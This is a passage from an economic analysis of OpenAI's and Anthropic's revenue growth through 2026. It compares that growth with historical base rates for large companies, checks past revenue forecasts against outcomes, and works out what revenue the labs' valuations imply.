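On these rough figures, the labs could have earned only about $160 billion a year at the start of 2026 even if their models had been perfect substitutes for office workers. Scarcity might have raised the price, and Dwarkesh Patel thought labs could earn several times as much per gigawatt from full AGI, but revenue would still have fallen short of trillions. The third step of the wage-bill test therefore fails in the short run. But a compute shortage cannot explain the whole gap, because the labs were earning only about a fifth of the $160 billion.

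Patel's experience with his own podcast is better evidence than revenue that AI still lacks some abilities, though it is only one small business. For years, he has tried to build AI tools for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The work involves only text, and he needs no permission from a legal department, so slow corporate procurement clearly isn't holding him back. He still hires people, because the models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" and he can't teach them to improve as he would an employee.

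### Amodei's two exponentials

Patel put the argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei described two fast exponential trends, one in AI's abilities and a delayed one in its spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

His main example was Claude Code. A programmer at a large company could start using it as easily as one at a startup, yet large companies adopt it many months later. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers have to plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Both groups can buy the same product, so the delay can't be due to a difference in the model's ability. This is good evidence that slow diffusion is real, but a delay of months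 is far too short to explain a thousandfold gap between revenue and wages.

Patel replied that some people talk as if AI were already "basically at AGI" and only diffusion were holding it back. Amodei did not believe that either. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* objects that Patel was retreating to a different claim. "We do not have AGI" is much easier to defend than "slow diffusion is an excuse", and low revenue supports only the first claim.

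Amodei and Patel disagreed mainly about learning on the job. Amodei said that a model can read a whole codebase at once and learn what a new programmer might need six months to pick up. Patel thought programming was a special case, because most of what a programmer needs to know is written down in the code. Amodei answered that broad training and the ability to learn from long inputs might be enough to produce AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a data center". Even if they weren't, he thought they would be enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue.

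Amodei put the chance of the "country of geniuses" arriving within one to three years at about 50%, and within ten years at 90%. In his slow scenario, it arrives in 2028, with revenue in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later. He found it hard to imagine revenue taking longer than that to reach the trillions. He also suggested that AI might raise economic growth to 10% to 20% a year, which would be extraordinary but below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

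Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as it could. Amodei explained that a lab has to reserve data centers a year or two before it needs them. Continued tenfold growth would take Anthropic's revenue from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Buying $1 trillion of compute a year on that assumption would bankrupt Anthropic if it earned only $800 billion, or if the growth came a year late. So Anthropic bought enough to do well if sales grew fast, but not enough to sustain tenfold growth.

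Patel thought this caution fitted someone who expected trillions in about ten years. But it is also reasonable for someone who expects them by 2030, because a lab that buys too little would lose some sales, while buying too much could destroy it. Amodei guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat during 2026, but it sped up.

### Longer tasks and a change of mind

AI's abilities also grew quickly in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Around the time of Patel's essay, the longest time horizon was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new,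 harder set of tasks by November 2026, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The labs' combined revenue more than quadrupled over roughly the same period. This fits Patel's view that AI's ability limits sales, but it also fits Amodei's view, since both of his trends were rising.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The people METR times are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so a 27-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do three days of an experienced employee's work. The measure leaves out most of what workers learn on the job, and learning on the job is the ability Patel thinks AI is missing.

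AI does much less well on work that is harder to specify or score:

- METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
- OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

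In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's results to argue that forecasts based on METR's tasks greatly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces. The gap is large, but the success rate on OpenAI's tasks doubled in seven months.

Patel changed his forecast that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, which earlier in the year he would have said was most of a decade away. He first cites evidence from mathematics and AI research rather than sales. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better, because a lab can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient. In December 2025, he had called it "super implausible"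 that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AGI.

Patel still claims that AI's ability limits its revenue. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that its poor learning makes it less productive. He says OpenAI's GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". But he has changed his view of how soon automated research will fix this.

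His revenue forecast already looks too low. The labs' revenue passed $100 billion in the summer of 2026 without the progress in learning on the job that he had expected to come first, and Dylan Patel expects them to earn hundreds of billions in 2027. Amodei was therefore right that sales could grow very large without that progress, though his claim that they could reach trillions is not yet confirmed. If Patel's new forecast is correct, the wage-bill test also gives little warning, because revenue could remain a small fraction of wages until shortly before AI became able to do most knowledge work.

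## How long fast growth has lasted at other technology companies

How soon the labs could earn trillions depends mainly on how long their revenue keeps growing fast. A starting estimate is the base rate, or how often similar companies have sustained such growth. Companies that already sell more than $10 billion a year have almost never doubled their sales within a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, so the record is more useful for predicting whether their growth will slow than when.

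### How rarely large companies double their sales

Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, studied US public companies in all industries from 1950 to 2024. They measured average annual growth over five-year periods and grouped the results by starting sales, in 2024 dollars. The results can include many periods from the same company.

Companies that started with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales grew by an average of 7.0% a year, across 18,897 periods. In about one period in a thousand, growth averaged 55% to 60% a year, which multiplies sales roughly tenfold in five years. Average growth never reached 108% a year, the rate OpenAI needed to meet its 2025 forecast for 2029. Companies that started with $8 billion to $12 billion grew more slowly, by 5.7% a year, and their growth rates varied less. No company with at least $6.5 billion in sales averaged 73% a year for five years.

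Both labs were recently in the $2 billion to $5 billion group, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025. If their revenue now stayed flat at the latest run rates, OpenAI's growth would still average 68% a year from 2024 to 2029, and Anthropic's would average 77% from 2025 to 2030. Both rates are higher than those of nearly every company in the sample.

A five-year average can hide a single year of much faster growth. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, written in autumn 2025, found only three US companies that had more than doubled their sales in one year from a base above $10 billion, excluding growth through mergers.

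| Company | Doubling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Gilead Sciences (drugs) | $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 | Sales leveled off and fell within two years |
| Cheniere Energy (natural gas) | $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022 | Sales leveled off and fell within two years |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | Two doublings in a row, from about $28 billion | Sales kept growing, but more slowly |

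That makes four doublings. Mauboussin and Callahan's data include more than 16,400 five-year periods for companies with at least $6.5 billion in sales. If each period represents about one company in one starting year, a large company's chance of doubling in any given year is roughly one in several thousand. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different thresholds and years. Epoch AI also found its cases largely with chatbots, with some checking by hand, and may have missed a few.

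Doubling is more common between $1 billion and $10 billion, but still unusual. Epoch AI found four US companies in fifty years that went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Google, Uber, Cheniere and the vaccine maker Moderna. Alex Clayton of the investment firm Meritech compared Anthropic with more than 200 software companies that had gone public. None had matched its rise from $1 billion to $3 billion in the first five months of 2025, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. Snowflake, which sells cloud databases, took six quarters to go from $1 billion to $2 billion.

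Growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. Among fast-growing software firms, the growth rate has tended to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. The labs' combined revenue was growing by about 200% a year in 2024, when it started from $2.1 billion, and it has since doubled about six times. If the labs had followed the software pattern, their growth would by now be somewhere between these two rates:

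200% × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3% a year

200% × (2/3)⁶ ≈ 18% a year

Instead, their combined revenue more than quadrupled in the first ten or eleven months of 2026.

### From the first billion to the first hundred billion

The table shows how many years several businesses took to go from $1 billion to $10 billion in annual sales, and from there to $100 billion. Epoch AI supplies both figures for Google, the second for Facebook and Nvidia, and the first for OpenAI. The others come from company accounts. Amazon did not publish its cloud revenue in the early years, so the date when that revenue reached $1 billion a year (around 2011) is an estimate. Some counts would change by a year with a different adjustment for inflation.

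| Business | $1 billion to $10 billion | $10 billion to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 years | 10 years |
| Facebook (now Meta) | 4 years | 7 years |
| Amazon's cloud business | About 5 years | 8 years |
| Salesforce (business software) | 9 years | Not reached |
| ServiceNow (business software) | 9 years | Not reached |
| Nvidia | About 17 years | 8 years |
| OpenAI | 2 years | Not reached |
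| Anthropic | 1 year | Not reached |

Google's annual revenue grew from $1 billion to $10 billion nearly as fast as OpenAI's, but took another ten years to reach $100 billion. Epoch AI found seven US companies that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in under a decade, and their median growth over that period was about 30% a year. The fastest company worldwide was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which did it in five years.

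Anthropic's annual revenue passed $10 billion for the first time in 2026. To beat ByteDance, it has to pass $100 billion by 2030, which would take growth of only about 6% a year from October's run rate. *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (Axios, 2026) describes a search that found no company in any industry or era, including oil and wartime manufacturing, that had grown this fast at this size without acquisitions.

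Growth can speed up again after slowing, though. Amazon's cloud business grew by only 13% in 2023, when its sales were about $90 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew by 39%, to $45.98 billion for the quarter, according to Ehsan. Demand for AI drove the faster growth, and some of that demand came from Anthropic, although Amazon does not disclose how much.

### Nvidia, Zoom and Moderna

Sales surges at Zoom and Moderna ended quickly. Zoom, which sells video calls, had sales of $328 million in the three months to April 2020 and $664 million in the next three, as offices and schools closed. Its annual sales roughly quadrupled that fiscal year, then grew by 55% the next year and 7% the year after. Most people who needed video calls had started using them within a few months, and Microsoft and Google offered rival services.

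Moderna's sales rose from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, almost entirely from its Covid vaccine. They peaked at about $19 billion in 2022 and fell to less than $7 billion in 2023. Gilead's surge ended because its new drug cured hepatitis C, so each successful treatment left one fewer patient to treat. Cheniere's sales rose and then fell with the price of natural gas.

Nvidia's growth lasted much longer. After doubling twice, its sales rose by about another 65%, to about $215 billion a year, the figure the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz cites. Its customers have enormous budgets, and they keep buying because each generation of chips is better than the last. Nvidia is the best precedent for the labs' growth, but it isn't independent evidence that such growth can last. It is part of the same boom, because it sells chips to the labs and to the cloud companies that serve them.

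The labs look more like Nvidia than like Zoom or Moderna. No emergency forced customers to buy AI, most of them pay every month, and using a model does not remove the need for it. The labs' combined revenue has been multiplying for almost three years, longer than either pandemic surge lasted.

The comparison with Zoom could still hold if the investment boom is the temporary shock. Startups funded by investors buy a lot of AI, and some large companies may be spending heavily because they are afraid of falling behind. If the funding ran out or managers decided the spending wasn't worthwhile, revenue from usage fees could fall within weeks. Nobody outside the labs knows how much of the labs' revenue depends on such customers.

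### The slowdown of late 2026

Growth at both labs slowed in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to the amended prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company also warned that its run-rate growth would slow further, possibly sharply. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by about 49%, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion (*Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*, 2026), but its run rate then stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November.

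To convert a quarterly growth rate to a yearly one, assume the same growth for four quarters in a row:

yearly multiple = (1 + quarterly growth)⁴

The table does this for Anthropic. Each revenue figure is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. The figures come from another German report, *Anthropic Aktie*, which took them from the data firm Fiscal.ai.

| Quarter | Annualized revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Same pace for a full year |
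|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $1.5 billion | – | – |
| Second, 2025 | $3.1 billion | 107% | 18-fold |
| Third, 2025 | $5.5 billion | 77% | 10-fold |
| Fourth, 2025 | $8.2 billion | 49% | 5-fold |
| First, 2026 | $18.9 billion | 130% | 28-fold |
| Second, 2026 | $46.2 billion | 144% | 36-fold |
| Third, 2026 | $67.8 billion | 47% | 4.6-fold |

Even in the third quarter of 2026, when growth was slower, revenue grew at a rate equivalent to more than fourfold a year. Growth had also fallen to almost the same rate at the end of 2025, after slowing for two quarters in a row. Revenue then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters, so that earlier slowdown was not the top of an S-curve.

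Before the surge of early 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to each lab's run rate from the point where it reached $1 billion, and found growth of about 10-fold a year for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI. A trend in which Anthropic's growth slowed in July 2025 to sevenfold a year fitted the data better. Epoch AI called this weak evidence of a slowdown, but Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in a single quarter.

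Much the same thing happened in autumn 2026. Blodget (2026, *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*) calculated that Anthropic had earned about $5.4 billion in July. Early reports put the whole quarter at $16.8 billion, which left an average of $5.7 billion for August and September, hardly more than in July. Investors cut their forecasts for the year-end run rate to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic's run rate passed that level by the end of October, after growing 14% in a month. Revenue would grow 1.7-fold in a year at the pace of August and September, and almost fivefold at the pace of October.

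Blodget suggested three possible reasons for the slowdown: a seasonal lull in August, a shortage of computing capacity, or weaker growth in demand as customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese models. The prospectus provides some evidence on each:

- **Season.** October's rebound fits a summer lull, but the company is so young that its earlier summers are a poor guide to what is normal.
- **Capacity.** Anthropic bought computing power on short-term contracts that cost much more than its long-term ones. It would have had little reason to do this if it had capacity to spare.
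- **Prices.** Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown.

Mowshowitz instead attributed the slowdown to the models. Users disliked several of Anthropic's summer releases, while OpenAI's were impressive. He expected growth to pick up again once customers could use Claude Opus 5.5, which was better received. October's jump fits this explanation too.

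OpenAI's sales also followed the reception of its models. They surged after GPT-6 came out in September and stalled after the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. November's $50 billion was nearly 20% below the company's plan for the quarter, so the plan must have been about $62 billion. Even if OpenAI had met that plan, it would have grown by only about 25%, half as fast as in the previous three months.

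The stall looks less severe over a longer period. OpenAI's run rate was about $29 billion at the end of June, judging by the growth rate it gave investors. It then rose to $50 billion in five months, equivalent to 3.7-fold growth a year, slightly above its long-run trend. Measured from the end of 2025, growth was about 2.5-fold a year, below the trend.

If customers were moving from GPT-6.2 to Opus 5.5, Anthropic's October figures overstate the growth in demand for AI. OpenAI's run rate was flat, so the labs' combined run rate rose by only about 8% that month, equivalent to 2.6-fold growth a year. If that pace continued, it would be the slowest growth since the start of 2024, but one month of data isn't enough to show that it will continue.

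### Stacked S-curves

These periods of fast and slow growth fit the stacked S-curves that You and Bye use to explain the labs' growth, in which a bigger product starts growing quickly before the previous one has saturated its market.

In the invented example below, a lab launches three products, each with a market ten times as large as the one before. The first could be a chatbot, the second a coding agent and the third an agent for general office work. Each follows an S-curve of the same shape, two years apart. Revenue is in billions of dollars.

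| Year | First product | Second product | Third product | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.1 | – |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 5.8 | 2.7-fold |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 25 | 4.3-fold |
| 4 | 4 | 38 | 19 | 61 | 2.4-fold |
| 5 | 4 | 40 | 200 | 244 | 4.0-fold |
| 6 | 4 | 40 | 381 | 425 | 1.7-fold |
| 7 | 4 | 40 | 399 | 443 | 1.04-fold |

Growth slows in year 4 and again in year 6. The first slowdown is only a gap between products, while the second is the end of the boom, because the lab has no fourth product. An observer in year 4 could not have worked out from total revenue alone which kind of slowdown it was. They would also have needed to know that the third product was selling well, or that a much better one was coming.

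The labs' history fits this pattern fairly well, with one surge from ChatGPT and another from coding agents. You and Bye note that the second surge may already be fading, because combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. They warn that the dates of the underlying reports are too uncertain to take these doubling times literally.

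However, this idea can fit almost any growth record, because faster growth can be explained as a new curve starting and slower growth as the old one leveling off. To test it, someone would have to predict which new ability will start the next surge and how large its market is. One of You and Bye's candidates is office work beyond programming. If that comes next, sales to accountants, lawyers or managers should rise quickly soon after a model becomes clearly better at their work. If models improved greatly at such work and sales barely rose, the next curve would depend on something other than ability.

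### Better models or more customers

Revenue growth from better models can last longer than growth from wider adoption of existing ones, but the two are hard to separate because each improvement gives the labs something new for customers to adopt.

According to Anthropic's accounts, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers who had been paying a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. This measure excludes individual Claude subscriptions. If subscriptions made up about a sixth of revenue a year earlier, as they did over 2025 as a whole, the existing customers counted in the measure now account for about 60% of revenue. The rest comes from new customers and subscribers.

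That seems to favor better models, but Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history* points out that the measure counts any business that spent at least $1 in the earlier quarter. It therefore includes firms that have since extended a tiny trial to all their staff. The 900% is also an average, so a few very large buyers can raise it. The top five customers provided 21% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO.

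The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, almost exactly in proportion to revenue. The increase may mostly reflect older customers buying more, rather than new customers, because a firm whose spending rose from $50,000 to $450,000 would also be added to the count.

OnlyCFO also reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. This shows how quickly customers switch to new models, but not how much they would have spent without them, because many would have kept using the old ones.

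Better evidence would come from data that the labs have but do not publish:

- **Spending on one model over time.** If customers use more and more of the same model in the months before its successor arrives, the growth comes from diffusion. If usage stays flat and jumps with each release, better models are responsible.
- **Spending by programmers who already use AI every day.** Diffusion can add little at a firm where every programmer has a coding agent, so further growth there would have to come mainly from more capable models or new uses for them.
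- **Price and quantity.** Revenue can stall while usage soars if prices are falling. A slowdown caused by price cuts would mean something quite different from one caused by customers losing interest.

The jumps and stalls in revenue around GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and Opus 5.5 suggest that model quality strongly affects at least which lab gets the money. Much of that effect could come from customers switching between labs, which doesn't add to the labs' combined revenue. A release that raised one lab's sales without reducing the other's would be stronger evidence that better models increase demand.

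### Whether software companies are the right comparison

Investors usually compare the labs with software companies, which also sell to businesses over the internet and can add customers quickly. But most business software companies charge a fixed price per user. Once a customer has Salesforce accounts for all its salespeople, its spending can grow only through hiring, higher prices or extra products. The labs' usage fees can also grow as each employee uses more, because a programmer can run one coding agent or twenty.

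Snowflake is a fairer comparison because it also charges by usage. Its net revenue retention was about 150% when it listed on the stock market, compared with Anthropic's 900%. So usage fees alone can't explain why the labs have grown so much faster. The wider range of work that AI can do probably explains more of the difference.

Comparing the labs with software companies may also make the labs' revenue look safer than it is. A software firm can sell the same basic product for many years, and its customers often find it slow and expensive to switch to a rival. A lab has to replace its best-selling models every few months, and many of its customers can switch to another lab's model with little effort. A lab's sales could therefore fall faster than a software firm's, though they could also keep growing for longer.

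Widening the comparison to all industries doesn't produce a closer match. Morgan Stanley, which published Mauboussin and Callahan's study, noted in a follow-up that many groundbreaking technologies have appeared since 1950, so the sample already includes companies that benefited from them. Most of the companies with the fastest sales growth achieved it by buying other companies. But businesses that rely more on software and ideas than on factories have shown that they can grow fast, and Morgan Stanley says that nothing in the record makes OpenAI's forecasts unachievable. Epoch AI adds that six of its seven examples reached $100 billion in the past fifteen years, which may mean that such growth is becoming easier.

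The labs' growth rate will very probably fall, as software companies' growth rates did, but those companies are a poor guide to how much revenue the labs will have when it does. Nvidia is the only close precedent for what investors now expect. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, analysts on average expect Anthropic's revenue to rise from $54.6 billion in 2026 to $126.9 billion in 2027. Nvidia more than doubled its sales from about $61 billion in one year, but did not double them again the next.

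## How past revenue forecasts have fared

Analysts expect Anthropic's revenue to more than double again in 2027. Forecasters have predicted AI revenue since at least 2024, and enough of those predictions can now be checked to judge how accurate such forecasts are. Most forecasts for 2025 were close to actual revenue. Forecasts for 2026 missed, some too high and others too low, and Anthropic's own plan was off by the most.

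The oldest forecast here comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict that year's AI progress, and Epoch AI later analyzed their answers. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows an imaginary leading lab. The lab's revenue run rates come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and its full-year revenue comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions by several groups, including superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. Some of the labs' plans come from The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, which relayed reporting by The Information.

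Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. "Close" means within 20% of the outcome.

| Forecaster and date | Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Run rate, one large company | 100 by mid-2026 | 65 (Anthropic, end of July) | Too high | *Situational Awareness* |
| Survey median, around January 2025 | Run rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 16 at end of 2025 | 30.4 | Too low | Epoch AI |
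| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Run rate, largest lab | 18 at end of 2025 | 21.4 (OpenAI) | Close | AI Futures Project |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Run rate, largest lab | 38 in September 2026 | 71 (Anthropic) | Too low | Todd |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Run rate, largest lab | 55 during 2026 | 81 (Anthropic, October) | Too low | AI Futures Project |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Run rate | 20 at end of 2025 | 21.4 | Close | The Decoder |
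| Superforecasters, 2025–26 | Run rate, both labs | 90 at end of 2026 | 131 by late November | Too low | Todd |
| Todd, 2025–26 | Run rate, frontier labs | 225 at end of 2026 | 131 by late November | Probably too high | Todd |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Anthropic overtakes OpenAI | By mid-2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Close | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Run rate | 70 at end of 2026 | 50 at end of November | Probably too high | Dina |
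| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Full year, largest lab | 14 in 2025 | 13.1 (OpenAI) | Close | AI 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Full year, largest lab | 45 in 2026 | About 55 (analysts' estimate for Anthropic) | Probably close | AI 2027 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Full year | 4.7 in 2025 | 4.6 | Close | The Decoder |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Full year | 15.2 in 2026 | 33.2 in nine months | Far too low | The Decoder |
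| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Full year | About 30 in 2026 | About 35 (derived) | Probably close | Epoch AI |

### Where outside forecasters went wrong

Aschenbrenner noticed that OpenAI's run rate had doubled in about six months. He extended that pace from an assumed $10 billion in early 2025 and projected that a single company, such as Google or Microsoft, would reach $100 billion around mid-2026. The two labs' combined revenue doubled at about that pace, but it took both labs together to reach $100 billion, in July 2026. Their combined run rate was only about $55 billion as late as March, so how accurate the forecast looked depended heavily on the month of the check.

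The AI Digest survey gave respondents a combined run rate for the labs of $4.7 billion, which was outdated because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the run rate was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct figure. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

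These respondents were not skeptical about AI, since half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted the models' improvement fairly well and some test scores almost exactly. For example, they predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and the best model reached 40.7%. They still underestimated revenue by nearly half, so accurate forecasts of test scores do not guarantee accurate forecasts of sales.

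*AI 2027* shows the same gap between AI's abilities and its revenue. By early 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall, although revenue was slightly ahead of it. Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%. The revenue forecast started from OpenAI's sales in 2023 and 2024 and assumed growth would slow only slightly each year because customers would pay high prices for AI agents. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write parts of the scenario, argued that OpenAI could reach a $100 billion run rate by mid-2027. Anthropic now needs to grow by only another 23% to reach that figure before OpenAI.

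*AI 2027*'s revenue forecasts for 2026 look more accurate for the full year than as run rates. Anthropic began the year at a run rate of $9 billion, half of what the scenario forecast for its leading lab, but was far ahead of the scenario by autumn. These errors partly cancel out in the annual total.

The superforecasters' $90 billion is three times the labs' combined run rate at the end of 2025, so it would have been right if growth had returned to its 2024 pace. Todd says many of his early forecasts about AI were too low for a similar reason. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. Across all the topics Todd scored, AI experts did better than superforecasters but were also too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months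 tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd thinks revenue is the one subject on which he may have been too optimistic. His median forecast was that the labs' combined run rate would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which would require a rise of about 70% in December. The outcome should still fall within the range he gave.

Epoch AI extended the trends it had fitted to Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue run rates and correctly forecast when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. It called this method aggressive and noted reports that both companies were planning for slower growth. Anthropic grew faster than the projected tenfold a year and OpenAI grew slower than the projected 3.4-fold, and both differences made Anthropic overtake OpenAI sooner than the trends implied.

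Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion. Different accounting does not explain why Anthropic was ahead. At February's pace, Azure customers were spending about $3 billion a quarter on OpenAI's models, and adding all of that to OpenAI's revenue would still leave it almost $2 billion behind.

### The labs' own plans

In 2025, Anthropic planned for full-year revenue of up to $4.7 billion that year, $15.2 billion in 2026, $38.9 billion in 2027 and $70 billion in 2028. Its run rate passed $70 billion around the end of September 2026, but a run rate annualizes revenue from a shorter period, so it isn't directly comparable with the plan. Analysts expect Anthropic to book about $55 billion in 2026, which is between the planned levels for 2027 and 2028. If they are right, full-year revenue would pass $70 billion in 2027, one year ahead of plan rather than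 two.

OpenAI has repeatedly raised its revenue targets. In internal documents from 2024, it projected that it would reach $100 billion a year in 2029, according to The Daily Upside. By autumn 2025 it expected to reach that level in 2028, and at the end of October its chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at 2027 (Ma, 2025). In 2025 it projected revenue of $200 billion for 2030, and by February 2026 it had raised that figure to more than $280 billion, a person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2026).

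In the same October interview, an investor asked Altman how a company with $13 billion in annual revenue could afford $1.4 trillion in spending commitments. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that." OpenAI booked $13.07 billion for 2025, almost exactly the investor's figure. Altman's answer makes sense only if he meant the run rate, which reached about $21 billion by the end of December.

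OpenAI is doing better against its one-year plan than against its latest three-month forecast. In autumn 2025, OpenAI planned for revenue to grow 2.3-fold in 2026, to about $30 billion. Judging by February's run rate, the first quarter probably brought in about $6 billion. OpenAI booked $16.7 billion in the second and third quarters combined, and a fourth quarter at November's pace would add $12.5 billion. The total for the year would be roughly $35 billion.

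In October 2026, OpenAI told investors that its run rate would reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. People familiar with the talks said that sales to businesses would provide most of the growth (Dina). These sales had just doubled in a quarter to become more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to FutureSearch. OpenAI seems to have assumed that growth would continue at the pace of its best quarter. But its run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, so it would have to grow 40% in a month to meet the forecast.

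A company raising money has reason to promise fast growth but also to choose targets it can beat, so a lab's revenue plan is not a neutral best guess. Anthropic's $70 billion forecast was the top of its range and still proved too low.

OpenAI and Anthropic now plan for much slower growth than they have had. Anthropic's reported revenue target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion, nearly three times its previous target. If its 2027 revenue reaches the $127 billion that analysts expect, it would need to grow by only about 54% the next year to meet the new target. OpenAI would have to grow by about 60% a year from its current run rate to reach $280 billion in revenue in 2030. Both plans are far below the yearly tripling that would bring combined revenue to $10 trillion in 2030.

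### What investors are paying for

Share prices also contain a forecast, because investors in a fast-growing company are mostly paying for profits it has yet to earn. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83, and they closed the first day at about $97. That price valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that employees and others have the right to receive later (The Paypers (2026)). OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, before counting the new money.

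To turn a valuation into a revenue forecast, one has to assume a net margin (profit as a share of revenue) and an earnings multiple (the company's value divided by its yearly profit):

revenue needed = company value ÷ (net margin × earnings multiple)

With a 20% margin and a multiple of 25, each dollar of revenue supports $5 of value, so Anthropic would need $360 billion in revenue to justify a valuation of $1.8 trillion today. If investors also require a 10% annual return, the company must be worth 46% more by late 2030, or about $2.6 trillion, and its revenue must be about $527 billion.

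The table shows this calculation for three sets of assumptions. It leaves out dividends and any new shares the companies may issue, and it uses Anthropic's fully diluted value. Using the lower value of $1.3 trillion would reduce Anthropic's figures by 28%.

| Net margin | Earnings multiple | Anthropic's revenue needed in 2030 | OpenAI's revenue needed in 2030 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | $1,318 billion | $915 billion | $2.2 trillion |
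| 20% | 25 | $527 billion | $366 billion | $0.9 trillion |
| 30% | 30 | $293 billion | $203 billion | $0.5 trillion |

Under the middle assumptions, Anthropic's 2028 revenue target of $195 billion would support a value of $975 billion that year, or about $800 billion today, which is less than half its price of $1.8 trillion. Justifying that price would require revenue to keep growing by about 64% a year from 2028 to 2030, or by 23% a year with a 30% margin and a multiple of 30. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026, and this figure leaves out some costs that a net margin includes. The two lower rows of the table therefore depend on Anthropic becoming much more profitable.

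In those two rows, the labs together earn $500 billion to $900 billion in 2030. This is close to Patel's December 2025 forecast of hundreds of billions by 2030. It also fits the more optimistic version of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, in which sales keep rising for decades, but not an early leveling-off. At October's run rate of $81 billion, Anthropic would be worth only about $400 billion under the middle assumptions.

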